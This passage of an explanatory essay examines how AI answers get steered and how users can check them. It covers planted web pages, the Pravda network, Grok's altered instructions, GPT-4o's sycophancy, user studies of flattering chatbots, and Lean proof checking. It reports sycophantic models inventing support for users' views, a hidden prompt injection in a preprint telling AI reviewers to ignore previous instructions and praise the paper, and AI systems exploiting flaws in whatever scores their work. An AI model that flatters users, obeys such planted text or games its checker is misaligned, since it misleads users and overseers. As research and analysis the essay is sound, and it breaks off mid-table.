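On 15 May 2026, Google expanded the definition of spam at the start of its spam policy to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to Search Engine Land, the policy had previously defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating the search system to make pages rank highly. Google enforces the policy with automated systems and some human review, and sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

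The change may be smaller than it sounds. Google's *Latest documentation updates* calls it a clarification, and Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reports that the company says it already enforced these rules. The Fudan tests took place before the announcement, so they can't show whether it made a difference. The policy covers only Google Search, so Google's decision to drop the website of invented statistics didn't stop ChatGPT from citing it.

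### The dispute over Pravda

Governments also have reasons to plant content. The "Pravda" network, unrelated to the Soviet newspaper, consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. That is far more than people are likely to read, and many researchers think the network published them for AI systems to collect, a practice they call "LLM grooming".

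In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims spread by a Russian fake news network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, they identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%.

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published a reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025), only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of grooming and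 attributed the references to these sites to "data voids", subjects with few good sources, so that a search returns whatever is available.

The two figures can't be compared directly. The studies used different chatbots and different questions, and they took place months apart, while the companies were changing their products. NewsGuard chose claims that it already knew the network had spread. That is a reasonable way to test whether chatbots can resist those claims, but we can learn little from it about how often ordinary users encounter them. The reply had a different weakness, since its 13 prompts could easily miss the subjects where the network is most successful.

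The two explanations are also more compatible than the argument implies. A data void may explain why a search found a Pravda page, but somebody still had to publish it. Planting false stories works best in data voids, where good sources are scarce, and a propagandist who understands this will look for them or create them by inventing stories that nobody has had time to debunk. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly attributes some chatbot errors to false stories that have spread through many websites and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

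For a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true, the publisher's intention matters less than whether the chatbot would have said the same thing if the claim were false. But the remedy depends on the explanation. Accurate reporting can fill a data void, whereas a network that can publish millions of articles may move on to another subject.

Newer research also offers some evidence for grooming. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. It also reports signs that models have absorbed some of this material. If so, Pravda could influence a chatbot's answers even when it isn't searching the web, and no citation would reveal the source. However, a model can train on a false claim along with many corrections and still answer correctly, so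 we can't tell from the articles' presence in the archive how many answers they have changed.

### Questions with few competing sources

These cases suggest that planting works best on questions that few other pages answer. Nobody else had written about hot-dog rankings or the Cactus Gravity Protocol. When many people had already discussed a question, as with the future of junior programmers, planted articles had much less effect. Germain similarly expects AI tools to explain Plato's main ideas well, because many sources agree on them, but warns against relying on them for product recommendations, breaking news or details about a local restaurant.

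The invented keyboard is an awkward case because the English-language tools ignored it even though no other page mentioned it. This may be because the researchers asked which keyboard someone should buy, a question that plenty of pages about real keyboards answer. If so, the number of competing sources would matter, rather than how obscure the planted claim is. Liu and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations, because the topic, the amount of competition and the kind of question all changed together.

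A popular subject can also include questions that few people have written about. Millions of people write about health, but very few have written about a particular new supplement. The number of pages can also mislead, because the Pravda network's 150 sites mostly repeat one another and a chatbot that counts them as separate sources will be too confident.

All this is good news for Ruth and fairly good news for Leila, because so many accurate pages give the year the Forth Bridge opened. But it isn't direct evidence about Leila's case, because the Fudan and Cornell researchers planted new things for the tools to find and did not try to contradict a well-documented fact. The Pravda audits come closest to testing that, because reliable sources had already debunked many of the claims. Chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time in one study and a twentieth in the other, and those rates are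 too far apart for Leila to infer much about her own case.

Readers can use this pattern without investigating any particular answer. But people often ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't know it, so they can't tell how many independent sources there are.

### When the company changes the answer

A developer can steer a system's outputs without having to compete with other sources. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users of X, the social network Musk also owns, asked it about other things, such as a baseball player's salary. The claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide is false, and Musk had promoted it himself.

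xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which the company said broke its rules. xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

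This is the company's own account, and outsiders couldn't check most of it. Whoever made the change, people noticed it because answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about baseball, brought up South Africa. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, each user would have seen an ordinary-looking answer.

Something similar had happened in February. Users got Grok to display its instructions and found that it was supposed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added this instruction without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction kept some of the evidence out of the answer without stating anything false, so a user could have checked every sentence and still come away with the wrong impression.

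On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI later said that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The incident involved no hidden instruction, and apparently nobody intended the result. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

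OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to several training changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that together these changes weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. This fits the suspicion that human approval encourages models to agree, though Yang and colleagues found only mixed evidence for it in small models. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't establish how much the new reward contributed.

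The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users who gave an answer a thumbs up because it was pleasant to read did not know that this might help make the chatbot more flattering for everyone else.

Only the Grok changes look like manipulation as defined earlier, because someone wanted the model to give a particular answer whether or not it was true. GPT-4o became easier to steer, but nobody was steering it towards a particular conclusion. OpenAI's later promise not to compromise objectivity through hidden messages wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o change, which was in the model itself and wasn't deliberate.

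In both cases, the company's change reached every user of the affected version at once, so even comparing answers with a friend wouldn't have revealed it. Planted content sometimes leaves a citation that the reader can open, but a changed instruction or a retrained model leaves no such trace in the answer.

Developers can change a chatbot's answers even on well-documented subjects. Thousands of reporters have written about South Africa and about Musk, so an outsider would find it hard to change a chatbot's answers about them with a few web pages. But more people watch developers than watch a stranger with a website. Users noticed the Grok and GPT-4o changes within days, though both were obvious.

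### Why incidents don't give a rate

These stories don't show whether chatbots are usually or rarely compromised, even though most of them are about silly or short-lived errors. Estimating a rate requires counting all the answers in which steering could have happened, including the ordinary ones that nobody wrote about.

News reports are an especially poor sample. A reporter who gets a chatbot to call him a hot-dog champion has a story, while one whose page has no effect usually doesn't, so planting claims looks easier than it is. (We know about Notopoulos's failure mainly because Germain had succeeded first.) But a company that successfully plants a review has every reason to keep quiet, and a subtle change to a chatbot's instructions may never be discovered. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

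Controlled tests do give rates, but only for what happens after somebody has planted something. Suppose a planted recommendation shows up in 30% of reports on topics where someone has planted one, which is about the middle of the range Zhang and colleagues found. If people have planted recommendations for 2% of the product questions users ask, 0.6% of all reports on product questions will contain one. If they have done so for half of the questions, 15% will. The 2% and the 50% are made up, because no study has measured the share of questions for which people have planted recommendations. That share is also the main thing missing from any estimate of *q*, the earlier section's term for the probability that a model has read planted content.

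Germain mentions a study that comes a little closer. It found that when people asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, the answer cited a company's own list, with that company at the top, in about 44% of cases. This figure measures how often self-interested pages get into such answers, but not how often the recommendation was bad, since a company that ranks itself first may sometimes deserve to be there.

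A broader audit measured how often claims in Google's AI Overviews lack support in the pages they cite or contradict them. WashU (2026), the university in St. Louis, reports that its researchers ran 55,393 Google searches on trending topics between March and April 2026. AI Overviews appeared for 13.7% of them. The researchers split these overviews into 98,020 checkable claims, compared each with the web pages that the overview cited, and found that about 11% were unsupported or contradicted. This rate applies to one product over that period.

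But that rate measures a different kind of error. The researchers checked whether the overviews matched their sources, not whether the sources were true. An overview that accurately summarised Germain's page, which said he had won, would have passed.

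## Studies of users: do people notice when an answer has been bent?

Readers can correct for steering only if they notice it. Most studies of whether they notice use chatbots that agree too readily. In many of these studies, the chatbot agrees because of an instruction that participants can't see, so the results also bear on whether people would notice an operator's hidden instruction.

### Looking for a rule

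In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, and gave them 2-4-6 as an example. They tended to guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and test it with sets that fitted, such as 8-10-12. The actual rule was only that the numbers had to increase, so these tests kept succeeding and people became more confident in the wrong rule.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a version of this task in which GPT-5.1 supplied the examples. Here the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Each person saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated how likely the guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The AI then gave them two more sets, and they guessed again after each one.

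When the sets came from a list of random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, about as low as the 8.4% for a version instructed to choose sets that fitted the person's guess. With a version instructed to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, 11.8% found it. Even when a version chose sets to contradict the guess, only 14.1% found the rule. This may be because a set such as 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but still fits "even numbers going up", whereas a random set could rule out both.

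People who used the unmodified model became 5 points more confident on average, although nearly all of them were wrong. In the random group, confidence fell by 57 points. Most of that group didn't find the rule either, but they had learned that their first guess was bad.

More people dropped out of the random group than the others, and about 16% of that group never gave a final confidence rating. If a similar share gave no final guess, and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would be about 25%, still four times the unmodified model's. The claim that the unmodified model was equivalent to the confirming one is less secure, because Batista and Griffiths counted two discovery rates as equivalent if they were within about 12 percentage points of each other, a wide margin when one is only 6%.

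### How true examples mislead

The confirming AI told no lies, since every set it showed obeyed the rule, but its users still went wrong. To see why, suppose a learner thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two" or "any three even numbers", with numbers from 2 to 20. Eight sets fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second, counting every order and allowing repeats. If somebody picks a set at random from those that obey the rule, the chance of 8-10-12 is 1 in 8 under the first rule and 1 in 1,000 under the second. The likelihood ratio is 125, so seeing 8-10-12 should make her more than 99% sure of the first rule.

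But if the AI picked 8-10-12 because it fitted her guess, it would have picked it whichever rule was true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so she should stay at 50%. Her only mistake is about how the AI chose the example.

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. Let *p*(*h*) be the probability that a learner gives to a rule *h* after the first example. She picks a guess in proportion to these probabilities, and the AI draws its next example, *d*, from those that her guess predicts. If she treats *d* as a fair sample, then on average, over all the guesses and examples that could come up,

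E[*p*(*h* | *d*)] = *p*(*h*).

A large group of such learners would therefore get no closer to the truth by talking to the AI, however long they talked, but each would grow surer of her first guess.

This learner doesn't suspect the AI, but *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates learners who do. A user wonders about a question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and voices an opinion in each of 100 rounds. Each round, the chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.

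Half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round and they didn't suspect it. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence made this less common but didn't prevent it. Making users aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic didn't prevent it either. Chandra and colleagues compare this last result to a puzzle in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing what to investigate, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

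A chatbot must pose little danger to an ideal learner who understands its habits. If she starts from even odds and reasons correctly, at most about 1% of the claims she becomes 99% sure of will be false. So noticing these habits helps a great deal if people then reason correctly, but real users may not. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men kept their beliefs even after they suspected that their chatbots were flattering them.

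### Taking the user's side

In an April 2026 blog post, *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier described a study in which people trusted sycophantic answers more than balanced ones and, he wrote, couldn't tell them apart. The study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

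In two of the experiments, people imagined being in a dispute in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

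After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Trust in the AI was 6% to 9% higher when it approved.

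According to Fortune (2026), people rated the two kinds of reply as about equally objective. This finding is weaker than Schneier's claim that they couldn't tell the difference, because each person read only one kind and might have noticed a difference if shown both. But chatbot users are usually in the same position, since they don't see what a less agreeable model would have said.

The other replies were called "balanced", but they told people that they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people's dislike of criticism.

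In one of the experiments, some people were told that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. The second group trusted the writer less and thought the advice was worse, but the writer's approval influenced them as much as it did the first group.

### When agreement costs trust

In an online experiment with 100 people, by contrast, users relied less on a version of ChatGPT that had been instructed to agree with them. Half of them used this version and half used the standard one. They answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died, giving their own answer first and a final answer after any consultation. They had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the others. Of the 50 people given the standard version, 47 consulted it and followed it throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 given the agreeable version. People's ratings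 of the agreeable version's trustworthiness also fell.

Half the people in each group never saw the correct answers. Among those who had the agreeable version of the chatbot, 16 followed it throughout, and 15 of them said afterwards that its answers were neither reliable nor accurate. They could follow it without trusting it because following a chatbot that agrees with you means keeping your own guess.

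The two studies differ in how obvious the agreement was and in whether the questions had known answers. The quiz chatbot's agreement was deliberately extreme, and its users were looking for facts they didn't know, so they had reason to be suspicious when it endorsed whatever they guessed. The other study involved quarrels, where users can't look up who was right and approval of bad behaviour can sound thoughtful. When one user described pretending to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model replied that this seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

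*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) tested the first of these explanations more directly. In the study, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that began with a balanced overview and asked for their opinion. The chatbot then either took their side or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either full of praise or neutral. The table shows how authentic people found it, on a scale from 1 to 7.

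| Tone | Took the person's side | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Full of praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When a chatbot took the user's side, it seemed less authentic if it was also flattering and more authentic if its tone was neutral. Trust followed the same pattern. The effect was small. One person who got both praise and agreement compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Another, who got agreement in a neutral tone, thought it agreed because he was making good points.

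Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they varied the tone of the AI's replies. When a reply was warm and human-like, agreement added less to people's belief in the AI's integrity but was no less influential. People may therefore give a flattering AI less credit for integrity and still become more confident that they were right.

Sun and Wang also asked people whether the chatbot had seemed to change its opinions to match theirs. The version that took their side scored 4.58 out of 7 and the version that never took sides scored 4.01, so people noticed some difference, but not much. *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), an account of the study by Sun's university, the University of Florida, describes the shifts of opinion as much less noticeable without the compliments. That is plausible, but it is an inference from how authentic people found the chatbot, because the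 published scores for noticing combine both tones.

This experiment concerned opinions about self-driving cars, so it can't show whether people are more alert when a question has a known answer. To settle that, an experiment would need to vary both the tone and the type of question.

### A number in brackets

Citations ought to help readers notice a bad answer, because readers can check the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five, shown as numbers in square brackets. For some of those who saw citations, the software took the links at random from other people's questions.

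The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimated that real citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. They conclude that even random citations raise trust. By itself, the 0.13 gain could easily be due to chance, particularly because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

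The conclusion gets better support from how rarely people checked the citations. They had to move the mouse over a citation's number to see where it led, and they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%. In the other 90%, a random citation looked exactly like a real one, so any trust it added there must have come from the number itself. For the same reason, the gap between real and random citations probably comes more from differences between the groups of people than from the links.

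People who checked an answer trusted it less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. Ding and colleagues interpret the result this way, drawing on Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations, but they didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less. They had seen a clear sign that its citations were useless. This should have been an undercutting defeater for the later answers, but they apparently treated it as a single slip.

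### Explanations of right and wrong answers

The studies of trust ratings can't show whether people trust the right answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with 125 high-school graduates, split into five groups of 25 that saw different kinds of explanation. Each person judged whether an AI had correctly answered eight questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

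| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". They conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports a milder conclusion. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. With roughly 100 wrong answers in each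 group, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. People who saw the model's written reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides.

There is stronger evidence that explanations can give people a false sense of understanding. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the AI's own written reasoning. But a different model, which had no part in producing the answer, wrote the argument afterwards.

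### From ratings to justified belief

A trust rating can show that people's trust responds to the wrong things, such as a number in brackets, but a high rating isn't necessarily a mistake. Most of the answers Ding's participants rated about 8 out of 10 may well have been true. Ratings are also a poor guide to reliance. People in the quiz followed a chatbot they called unreliable, and an AI's approval influenced people who said they trusted it less.

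A user's rating of a chatbot also can't show whether a belief they formed from its answer is justified. Suppose a man becomes more confident that he was right in a quarrel because a chatbot approved of what he did. For a reliabilist, whether his belief is justified depends on how often the chatbot approves of people who were in the wrong, while for some internalists it depends only on whether he had any reason to be suspicious.

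Judgements of right and wrong answers are more informative, because they show how much a reader's own scrutiny adds. The careful reader in Iizuka's calculation judged 90% of answers correctly, and Palod's participants did far worse than that on questions they couldn't solve. At the rates in the first row of the table, if a chatbot were right 95% of the time, about 95.5% of the answers that people accepted would be right, so almost all the reliability would have to come from the chatbot.

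People can still learn from an AI system even if they are bad at spotting its false answers. Ruth might be just as bad at spotting a false date for the Forth Bridge, but she can still know the true one if false ones hardly ever reach her. Someone asking about a new supplement is more like Henry among the façades. If she can't spot a planted answer, she might not know the truth even when the answer she gets is true.

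## Ways of checking an output without trusting its source

Someone who can't spot a false answer by reading it may still be able to check it. Even Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they have independent support for what it tells them. But some checks take much more work than others, and all of them leave the reader relying on something else.

### Five familiar methods

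Magnus considers five ways people decide whether to believe what they read online. They ask whether the source is an authority, whether it has an expert's style and whether the claim is plausible. They also test the source on things they already know, or compare it with other sources. He argues that chatbots frustrate all five, although readers can still use plausibility to reject obvious nonsense.

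Magnus argues against treating a chatbot as an authority because it has a model of what people write but no model of the world they write about. A language model that learned chess from everything people have written about the game, including gossip about the players, might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or tell an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. Magnus considers the objection that researchers trained a model only on records of Othello games and found good evidence that it represented the state of the board. He replies that a chatbot was also trained on text about the game's history and Shakespeare's play, which could always lead it astray.

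This shows how a chatbot could go wrong, but not how often it does. A representation of the board might determine nearly every move even if an odd conversation could disrupt that representation. Models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is hard to explain if the models have learned only how mathematicians write.

Magnus's objection to judging by style has lasted better. He argues that a chatbot can sound like an expert on anything, and he borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between fluency in the language of a subject and the ability to contribute to it. People usually acquire the two together, but a chatbot's training can give it fluency without the ability to contribute.

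If a friend makes a plausible claim, you may believe it because she is asserting it and not just guessing. Magnus thinks a chatbot gives no such signal. This now varies by model, since some decline most of the questions they can't answer and others guess at more than half. Testing a chatbot on familiar material can also fail, as Magnus found when he asked ChatGPT about inductive risk.

The remaining method, which Magnus calls sampling, is to believe only what several sources agree on. He thinks asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. He also wonders why a reader who is going to consult traditional sources as well should use a chatbot at all.

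An answer can be much harder to find than to check. Someone who remembers a novel's plot but not its title can describe the plot to a chatbot, then look up the title it suggests and read the summary on the back cover. A library catalogue could not have found the book from that description. The chatbot only has to supply a good candidate for the reader to check, so it doesn't matter much if it is sometimes wrong.

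Using another AI system as the second source is riskier, because whoever wrote the text may have tried to steer the system that checks it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found an instruction hidden in a figure in a scientific preprint. It told any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and give the paper a good review. The letters were tiny and matched the colour of the graph, so a human reader would probably have missed them.

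Magnus advises against trusting a chatbot without a reason you can explain clearly. He doesn't claim to have proved that nobody should ever trust one, and he accepts that people can combine these methods and that there may be others.

### When the chatbot cites a page

In a paper he finished revising in May 2024, Magnus argued that accurate citation requires looking up real documents, which a model that only generates text doesn't do. Many chatbots now look things up, which answers much of his objection. If Leila's chatbot cites a page, she can open it and apply all the familiar methods to the page itself, such as finding out who published it and whether the same site is right about other bridges.

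A citation doesn't guarantee that a user can check an AI system's answer. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) argues that users must also be able to tell whether the source supports the particular claim, understand why the system selected that source, and challenge the answer if it doesn't hold up. A list of links at the end of a long answer may not let them do any of these things.

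Even a real source that supports the claim can mislead if it has been retracted. In a report in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. ChatGPT's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. GPT-4o is now old, but any system can make this mistake if it reads a paper without checking whether the journal has retracted it.

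People often skip the check even when it is easy. According to Retraction Watch, Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that doesn't exist. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained at least one such reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. They note that the sharpest rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. Looking up a title takes less than a minute, but each paper's authors, reviewers and editors had all failed to do it or missed the result. A student who later finds the same invented title in two published papers might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it exists.

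### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians have a much stronger check. They can write definitions, statements and proofs in the programming language Lean, precisely enough for a computer to verify them. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that he uses Lean mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified and that new proofs can build on.

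Take the claim that the sum of two even integers is even. Lean first needs a definition, such as that an integer *n* is even if *n* = *k* + *k* for some integer *k*. A proof could then go as follows:

1. Let *a* and *b* be even. By the definition, there are integers *k* and *m* such that *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m*.
2. Offer *k* + *m* as the integer that shows *a* + *b* to be even.
3. Use the laws of addition, which the library has already proved, to show that (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*) = (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*).

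A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that *k* + *m* is an integer, that the finished proof uses each law correctly, and that its last line is the statement to be proved. If step 2 mistakenly used *k* − *m*, step 3 would need an equation that doesn't follow from the laws of addition, and the kernel would reject the proof. It would also reject a proof with a gap that a human reader might skip over because the conclusion seemed obvious.

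A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or why. Suppose Daniel insists that the sum of two odd numbers is always odd until a chatbot agrees with him. The chatbot might write a persuasive argument in English, much as GPT-5 produced proofs of false statements in the BrokenMath tests. But unless the kernel has a fault, it will reject any proof the chatbot offers for his claim.

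Suppose, for illustration, that a model finds an acceptable proof for only 1% of true statements, and that the proof assistant's kernel wrongly accepts a proof for one false statement in a million. The likelihood ratio for an accepted proof is then 0.01 divided by 0.000001, or 10,000. A model can therefore be very bad at finding proofs without making the accepted ones doubtful. Pressure from a user could lead the model to assert many more falsehoods without making the kernel accept them.

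Mathematicians already use AI systems in this way. In the talk *Lean*, the language's creator, de Moura (2026), describes how two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, solved a problem with a $1,000 prize and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean code. No human could read it all, but the organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and announced the next day that it had full confidence in the result.

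Hardwig's physicists couldn't check their whole paper either, and had to rely on one another. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics as a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean removes much of the bottleneck because a mathematician can use a stranger's theorem without judging the stranger's competence or honesty.

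### 722 manuscripts and a sign error

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch explains that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof.

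None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, as we should expect, since Lean's kernel catches mistakes like a wrong sign. But this is very weak statistical evidence that the manuscripts with code are better, because all three withdrawals came from one error, and a single error placed at random would have had a 55% chance of landing in a manuscript without code. The reason to believe a theorem that Lean has checked is how the kernel works, not this record.

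Readers have to check the manuscripts without code by hand, as they would any other long argument from a chatbot, and this is slow. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of these manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own area. He thought seven were relevant, and Lean had verified only one.

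According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, another mathematician, Melissa Lee, asked a second AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the headline results. Its reply described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The outputs of two OpenAI models now conflicted. The second model's reply was a reason for caution, but it couldn't settle whether the proof was right.

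### Is it the right theorem?

A reader who accepts a theorem because Lean checked it still relies on Lean. Like other software, Lean has had bugs, and Xena mentions a soundness bug, which could have let Lean accept a proof of something false. The danger is greater when an AI system writes the proofs, because such systems sometimes exploit flaws in whatever scores their work. A person's mistake is unlikely to trigger a bug, but a system that tries millions of proofs might find one and use it.

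People can export a Lean proof and check it with other programs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. This is Magnus's sampling with sources that really are independent. Using one computer to check another isn't circular here, because the kernel applies fixed rules and has nothing in common with the statistical model that wrote the proof.

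Checking that the formal statement matches the claim people care about is harder, because the kernel can't do it. A file could define "even" as "equal to zero" and then correctly prove that the sum of two even numbers is zero. A Lean file can also contain a placeholder where a proof should be, or an extra assumption that makes the theorem trivial. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, but somebody has to read the list.

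theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes a passage in which Xena applies this to the October release. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, so this wasn't deception. A reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could still easily have got the wrong idea.

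OpenAI's earlier solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, raised a different difficulty. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observes that nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics, because anyone can run the published Lean proof. But a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So we can know that the theorem is true because Lean checked it, but Lean's check gives us no reason to believe the paper's argument.

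OpenAI also announced that it had used Lean to prove the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics. Proving existence is part of another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, doesn't dispute that the code proves what it states, but argues that it proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem specifically excludes. Running the kernel again won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether the announcement described the theorem accurately.

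Reading the statement is far easier than reading the proof. Given the library's definitions, the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, so a mathematician can check that those lines are correct and leave a 17-million-line proof to Lean's kernel. Most other people can't check even the statement, so the best way to mislead them with a genuine Lean proof would be to exaggerate what it proves.

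### A certificate for advice

A proof checker's kernel cannot check when the Forth Bridge opened or whether a student should buy a laptop or a tablet. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate" for recommendations with no known right answer. Vardi and Sedoc ask the model for a recommendation, then ask many related questions and record whether its preference changes. The tests come in four tiers, which the table illustrates with the question of whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

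| Tier | What changes | Example | Category if the model first changes its preference here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Ask the same question ten more times | No Warrant |
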